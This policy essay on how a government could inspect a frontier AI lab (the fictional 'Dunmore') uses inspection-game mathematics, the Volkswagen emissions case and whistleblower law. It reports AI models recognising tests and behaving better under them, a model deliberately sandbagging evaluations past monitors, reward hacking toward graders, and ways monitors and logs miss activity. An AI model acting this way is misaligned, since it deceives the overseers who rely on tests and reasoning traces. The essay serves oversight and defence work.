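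A high overall coverage figure can also hide a gap in monitoring dangerous work. OpenAI reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests where the Hugging Face attack began. Dunmore should report its coverage separately for each kind of work, starting with the most dangerous.

### Summaries written by the lab

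Officials with too much to read will be tempted to rely on the lab's summary, as bank examiners and site offices did. A dishonest lab could leave out an incident or describe it blandly, and even an honest lab could pass on a mistake, because its managers also rely on summaries. According to the paper on embedded assessments, Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively tested the stages of its monitoring in which software summarises suspicious activity and people review it. If the software drops an alert, the company may not know there was anything to report.

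The contract could require Dunmore to attach a numbered list of every alert and incident to its quarterly summary, including those it dismissed. Officials would pick 20 dismissed alerts and read the original records. If the lab had been wrong about 10% of all the alerts it dismissed, there would be an 88% chance of finding at least one such mistake among the 20. The officials would also see how long each review took, which matters because some monitoring happens only after the agent has acted.

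### Models that notice a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, even if it has no long-term plan to deceive anyone. The clues can be small, such as an invented company name or an unusually convenient chance to cheat. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over what the user asked for. It also found that awareness of oversight affects models' behaviour.

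Testers have relied on the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. METR found that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read this reasoning, compared with 52% when they couldn't. But the reasoning may be becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at controlling its written reasoning and at completing tasks without any. When researchers told Astra to do badly on tests deliberately, it could do so in ways that even monitors designed to catch this missed. The result doesn't show that Astra would do this without being told to, but an inspector would still be unwise to treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that a model is behaving well.

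A lab can also weaken the evidence by accident. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error made rewards depend partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of the episodes in one training process. Such rewards can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. If an auditor had asked only whether the company meant to do this, the company could truthfully have said no, and the auditor would have been misled.

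Apollo argued in a May 2026 paper that evaluators now need deeper access to the model's internals. A model computes millions of intermediate numbers as it works, and researchers can look for patterns in them that appear when the model seems to recognise a test. They can then suppress the pattern and run the test again. When Anthropic tried this in 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. If the model behaves much worse after suppression, the original score overstated how well it behaves. If nothing changes, that is only weak evidence that the original score was accurate, because the researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern.

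Apollo also proposes training-run assessments, in which outside evaluators study checkpoints from different stages of post-training, the rewards, and how the lab responded to warning signs. If an early checkpoint behaves badly in a test that the finished model passes, the evaluators could look for the stage at which the behaviour disappeared and examine whether training removed it or taught the model to hide it. The reasoning is sound, though Apollo would benefit if labs accepted the idea, because it intends to carry out these assessments itself.

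Internal logs provide another check because they show how the model behaves in actual use. Suppose Dunmore's model tried to bypass a restriction in none of 5,000 tests, but in 60 of 10,000 ordinary sessions with similar tasks. If it behaved the same way in both, the tests should have produced about 30 attempts. Such a gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the officials should stop relying on those tests. This is a good reason to give inspectors the logs even when a lab's test results look excellent.

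### Customers' conversations

Logs of internal use can contain customers' confidential information, because staff may use a model to go through customers' conversations when they investigate a complaint, search for misuse or study how people use the product. Dunmore can consent to an inspection of its own affairs, but its customers haven't agreed to let officials read their conversations. The Stored Communications Act also limits what communications companies can voluntarily give the government, though it isn't clear how far the Act applies to AI services.

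A lab might reasonably fear that the government would use an inspection team to watch its users. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about domestic surveillance. The contract should bar officials from using what they find for any purpose except overseeing the lab, with a narrow exception for threats to life.

Officials can answer most questions without reading what customers wrote. They could start with the time of a session, the model version, the tools the model used, the files it changed and any alerts. If a session looked suspicious, they could ask for the text with names and other personal details removed. The paper on embedded assessments gives the example of research centres for health data, where staff check material before it leaves the building. At Dunmore, somebody independent of the lab should review a sample of the deletions, since removing details that identify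 a customer might also remove evidence of an incident.

### Classified use

When the government is the customer, secrecy can also keep information from the lab. If a model runs on a classified network, the agency may hold the logs, and the lab's own safety staff may never see them. Most outside evaluators can't see them either. A fault that appeared only in military work could therefore go unreported to the people best able to fix it.

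Some agencies may not want Dunmore's resident officials to know that they are customers. The register could still include an entry with the weights' hash, the chip-hours used and the name of a cleared person to contact. The chip-hour totals would then add up without revealing the work. A cleared official could also compare the hash with that of the version the auditors examined. Matching hashes would show that the weights were the same, but different instructions or tools could still make the model behave differently.

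NIST's description of the May agreements mentions testing in classified environments and evaluators from across government, so the government already has some of the people and rooms it needs. These evaluators examine the model, but someone also has to examine how the agency uses it. The officials who bought the model are poorly placed to do this. An inspector general with the right clearances could read a sample of the classified logs and describe any fault to the lab, leaving out the operational details.

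## How much inspection deters cheating, and how the methods combine

No agency can check everything a lab does, so it has to decide how much inspection is enough. Mathematicians have worked on this question since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious studies (Avenhaus 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). An inspection game is a model in which one side decides whether to inspect and the other decides whether to cheat, and each tries to anticipate the other.

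### When cheating stops paying

Suppose that Dunmore, the imaginary lab, would gain *g* from a breach of its contract that nobody detected. If officials catch it, it loses the gain and pays a penalty *P*. The officials inspect with probability *p*, and an inspection detects an existing breach with probability *d*, so the chance of getting caught is *pd*. On average, cheating earns Dunmore:

(1 − *pd*) × *g* − *pd* × *P*

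Honesty earns nothing extra. Cheating is therefore a bad bet when the expression is below zero, which happens when:

*pd* > *g* / (*g* + *P*)

If a secret training run would be worth $100 million to Dunmore and the penalty is $300 million, the chance of detection must exceed 100/400, or 25%, to deter it. If inspections detect half of all breaches, they would have to take place more than half the time, for instance in a little over half of all quarters, chosen at random. If they detect only a fifth of breaches, even constant inspection wouldn't deter Dunmore.

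The calculation assumes that a lab that is caught gives up its gain. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) uses a version in which the cheat keeps the gain. The threshold is then *g*/*P*, or 33%, and the officials would have to inspect two-thirds of the time. A contract should therefore require Dunmore to delete or hand over any model from an undeclared run as well as pay the penalty, although its engineers would still keep what they learned.

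The chance of detection also depends on how much an inspection covers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and finds 80% of the faults in them. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three yearly audits. The paper concludes that better detection and better targeting help more than extra auditors. Its example only partly supports this, because finding every fault in the same eight controls would raise the yearly chance to 40%, while checking 12 controls at the 80% rate would raise it to 48%. The case for better detection therefore depends on its being cheaper than adding auditors, which it often is when software can do the checking.

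### Why a larger penalty might not reduce cheating

In the standard inspection game, raising the penalty for cheating doesn't make a lab cheat less, because the officials also respond to incentives.

Let *c* be the cost of an inspection and *L* the harm that the government averts by detecting a breach. If Dunmore cheats with probability *q*, an inspection averts harm worth *qdL* on average, so it is worth doing only if *qdL* is more than *c*. Suppose Dunmore cheated more often than that. The officials would inspect all the time, and cheating would stop paying. But if Dunmore then stopped cheating altogether, the officials would save their money and stay at home, and cheating would pay again. The two sides settle down only when Dunmore cheats just often enough to leave the officials undecided:

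*q* = *c* / (*dL*)

With an inspection cost of $1 million, a detection rate of one half and averted harm of $50 million, Dunmore cheats in 4% of quarters. A larger penalty doesn't change that rate, because the penalty isn't in the formula. If the penalty rises from $300 million to $900 million, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 25% to 10%, so the officials inspect in 20% of quarters instead of 50%. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the breach rate.

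Tsebelis (1989) made this argument in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because the weather doesn't react to the decision. But police do react to drivers, so it is a mistake to treat the chance of a patrol as fixed when working out how a higher fine would affect speeding.

### Objections to the model

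People don't behave quite as the model predicts. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play an inspection game for money, with a low penalty in some rounds and one about four times as high in others. The theory predicted that the high penalty would cut inspection from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. Inspection fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, found that players learned only slowly. The players were volunteers stealing small sums in a laboratory, and a company with lawyers might calculate more carefully, but the result is a good reason not to dismiss penalties.

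A second objection is that the government can commit to an inspection rate in advance instead of deciding each quarter whether to inspect. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy first and commits to it. If Dunmore knows that officials will inspect in 55% of quarters whatever happens, it has no reason to cheat in any of them. The officials will be tempted to skip visits to a lab that always passes, so the contract or the agency's budget has to require the visits. They should also avoid a fixed yearly quota, because the lab could count the visits and know when none were left. In von Stengel (2016), *Recursive inspection games*, the inspected side obeys the rules only as long as inspections remain.

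The model also treats the inspectors as if they were the government, but they are its employees. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* examines an authority that sees how many offenders its inspectors catch but not how hard they look. An inspector who finds nothing may have searched thoroughly at an honest lab or barely searched at all. A higher penalty can then even weaken deterrence, because it reduces the effort the authority can get from its inspectors.

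The number of breaches that inspectors find is therefore a poor measure of their work. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that if inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay and there would be no fines. An agency could instead judge its officials at Dunmore by planting a few harmless faults and counting how many they report.

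An official who raises a reasonable concern that turns out to be wrong shouldn't be penalized for it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to two AI models, one that solves problems and one that checks the answers. In its equations, the solver behaves better when the checker gets a larger reward for a correct catch, and worse when the checker gets a larger penalty for a false alarm. Bank examiners who felt pressure not to burden banks had the wrong incentives in this respect.

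Finally, a fine on a company may not deter some of the people who work there. A manager at Dunmore might collect a bonus for finishing a model early and leave before the company pays the penalty. Penalties for individuals, such as those under the law against lying to federal officials, can help deter people in that position.

### Punishing a supplier the government needs

A lab will discount a penalty that it doesn't expect the government to impose. If the government would go through with it only with probability *r*, the condition for deterrence becomes:

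*pd* > *g* / (*g* + *rP*)

Suppose Dunmore runs the model that the Pentagon uses every day, and its executives put the chance that a detected breach would bring the $300 million penalty at one in ten. The chance of detection needed to deter a breach then rises from 25% to 77%. Inspections that detect half of all breaches can't reach that threshold, however often they take place. In this example, such inspections can't deter Dunmore once *r*, the chance of the penalty after detection, falls below a third.

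Executives have reasons to expect leniency. The Pentagon needed months to move its classified work off Anthropic's models, and NNSA waived its own grade requirement for a contract extension when two weapons laboratories fell short of it. Officials can work out what would happen if the model stopped working, so the lab doesn't have to threaten anyone.

A smaller penalty that the government always imposes can deter more than a large one it rarely uses. If Dunmore were certain to pay $50 million, the threshold would be 67%, still high but lower than 77%. The agency could also choose penalties that don't interrupt its own service. For instance, Dunmore could deposit $100 million with a third party when it signs the agreement and forfeit the money after a proven breach. The agency could also bar Dunmore from bidding for new work. Keeping a second supplier ready makes every other penalty more believable,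 though it costs money in years when nothing goes wrong.

The labs depend on the government too. Leicht argues that AI policy now works largely through phone calls, because the labs are too cautious to risk refusing a White House request. He doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic would endanger their planned share offerings by suing. This dependence gives officials more power than they appear to have under the contracts, but it is an unreliable deterrent. Punishment deters cheating only if honest labs can expect to avoid it, and a lab that could lose favour over an unrelated political quarrel has less to gain from keeping honest records. Leicht calls this arrangement objectionable and would prefer legislation.

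### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

The best field evidence on the frequency of inspections comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where the same economists had tested reforms to factory audits. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The extra visits went to plants in that group at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

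The plants had the equipment to cut their emissions sharply, and the regulator could shut down a bad polluter. But it punished only the worst, which it was already visiting often. The plants it expected to be dirtiest could get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. The additional random visits found many more ordinary violators, whom the regulator rarely penalised, but no additional extreme ones. According to the researchers' own summary, Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, an average plant would have escaped punishment even if inspectors had come every day. Most of the plants that did respond had been just above the legal limit and moved to just below it.

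In terms of the inspection game, the experiment doubled *p* for plants where *P* was close to zero. A lab would react the same way if the only penalty in its contract were termination and everyone knew the government was saving that for a disaster. Dunmore could then leave 5% of its agent sessions unmonitored year after year without much risk.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment rather than a direct comparison, so it is less certain than the main result. It suggests that Dunmore's officials should spend most of their extra time where there are warning signs, such as a team whose chip-hours never add up. They should keep some random checks, because a lab that learns which signs attract attention can avoid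 showing them. The regulator in Gujarat had poor information even for choosing plants, since it judged each plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of half-hour visits. The researchers recommend continuous meters and milder, more certain penalties.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars show that even universal inspection can fail to catch cheating if the inspection is easy to recognise. American regulators require every new type of car to pass an emissions test before it goes on sale, so in the game's terms *p* was 100%. The test followed a published driving pattern, with the car on rollers. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect the test, and then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen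 oxides. The official test had almost no chance of detecting this.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35, and the other by a factor of 5 to 20. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in late 2014 it recalled cars for an update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The affair has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, but for six years the company had little reason to expect such a penalty.

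A lab could copy this deliberately by training a model to behave well whenever a prompt looks like a government test. It could also happen unintentionally, since models increasingly recognise tests. Checking test results against logs of ordinary use is the equivalent of driving the car on the road. Unlike the car regulators, a government customer is also a user, so it has its own logs, which Dunmore can't edit.

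*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents. Its model of the Hugging Face attack implies that the threat of an audit restrains agents only if the auditor sometimes catches one, which requires evidence the agents didn't supply. The paper doesn't discuss companies, but Volkswagen's success in cheating on the official emissions test fits this pattern.

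### Reports from staff

Many people at Volkswagen knew about the software, but regulators first learned of the problem from outside measurements. If staff had felt safe to report it, the deception might have ended years earlier. Employees know things that aren't in any log, such as why a manager told a team to leave out a test.

A breach is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. If 50 people know, there is a 64% chance that at least one will report it. If only five know, the chance is 10%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance with 50 people falls to 22%. The real chances could be higher or lower because colleagues influence one another. Still, protecting staff matters most for large projects.

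AI staff who report dangers have patchy legal protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that whistleblower laws for private companies mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, while many AI dangers aren't illegal. It also describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

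California's SB 53 protects reports of danger only if the risk is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who maintains Dunmore's cluster and notices a secret run might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but may not protect reports of a broken contract.

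The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who act in good faith. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Like the three bills on frontier AI, both proposals will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January.

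Two laws already give staff of federal contractors similar protection, one covering defence contractors and the other most civilian ones. Both protect an employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, gross mismanagement of a federal contract, or a violation of law related to one. The employee can report to Congress, an inspector general or the officials who oversee the contract, but these laws don't protect leaks to the press. An inspector general investigates any retaliation, normally within 180 days, and the employee can later sue.

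These laws have two gaps that matter for AI. They were written for ordinary contracts and grants, so a lab could argue that they don't apply to an "other transaction" agreement like those the Pentagon signed in 2025. An agency can close this gap by writing the same protection into its agreement. The laws also largely exclude work for intelligence agencies, which has separate rules.

Money is another obstacle. A whistleblower who starts a successful case under the False Claims Act usually receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In Raytheon's $8.4 million settlement over cybersecurity, the whistleblower received about $1.5 million, less than Kokotajlo had at stake in shares. The contract could forbid Dunmore from cancelling an employee's shares for talking to the resident officials, and could give every employee a private way to reach them.

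Officials still have to check what employees tell them, because an employee may see only part of a project, misunderstand it or bear a grudge. A report of a secret run is most useful when officials can learn from it which chips and dates to look up.

### Checks that share a source

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose Dunmore's residents, its security auditor and its outside evaluators each have a 50% chance of noticing a secret run. If each team has its own evidence, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will notice.

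Now suppose that all three teams read the same activity log, and that Dunmore removes the run from the log four times out of five. The teams can notice the run only in the remaining fifth of cases, so the overall chance of detection falls to 17.5%, below the 25% needed to deter Dunmore in the first example. A fourth team reading the same log would raise the chance to just under 19%. An electricity meter that Dunmore can't alter, with a 50% chance of revealing the run, would raise it to 59%.

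The same thing happened at Y-12, where three favourable opinions all rested on the contractor's self-assessment. An AI lab could unintentionally cause the same problem by preparing one good quarterly summary and giving it to everyone who asks.

Before paying for another layer of inspection, an agency should therefore ask where its evidence comes from. Dunmore has little control over the electricity supplier's readings, the chip manufacturer's invoices, the government's own logs, or what employees tell officials in private. It has more control over its own activity logs, though much less if it has to send the government a hash of them each night. Each important conclusion should be supported by at least one source that Dunmore has little control over.

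The table pairs each method with others that depend on different evidence.

| Method | What it sees | Cheapest way it fails | What covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident officials and embedded evaluators | Meetings, messages, live systems and the reasons for decisions | A small team keeps its work out of the channels they can read | Chip-hour totals checked against meters and invoices; reports from staff |
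| Security audits | Who can copy the weights, and whether the defences work on the day of the test | The lab prepares for an announced visit, or the agreed scope leaves out a site | Residents who see ordinary days; chip inventories that reveal other sites |
| Outside audits of safety claims | Whether a stated claim holds for the version tested | The lab supplies a different version, or the model behaves better under test | Hashes of the weights; logs of real use, including the government's own |
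| Training records | How much computing each declared run used, and on what data | The lab omits a small run or gives it a false label | Residents who ask what each job was for; reports from staff |
| Records of internal use | What models do in the lab's everyday work | A version is missing from the register, or officials read only the lab's summary | Chip-hour totals; access logs from storage systems that the agents don't control |
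| Reports from staff | Instructions and motives that nobody wrote down | Few people know, or those who do fear for their jobs and shares | Training and access records that can confirm a tip or reveal a breach without one |
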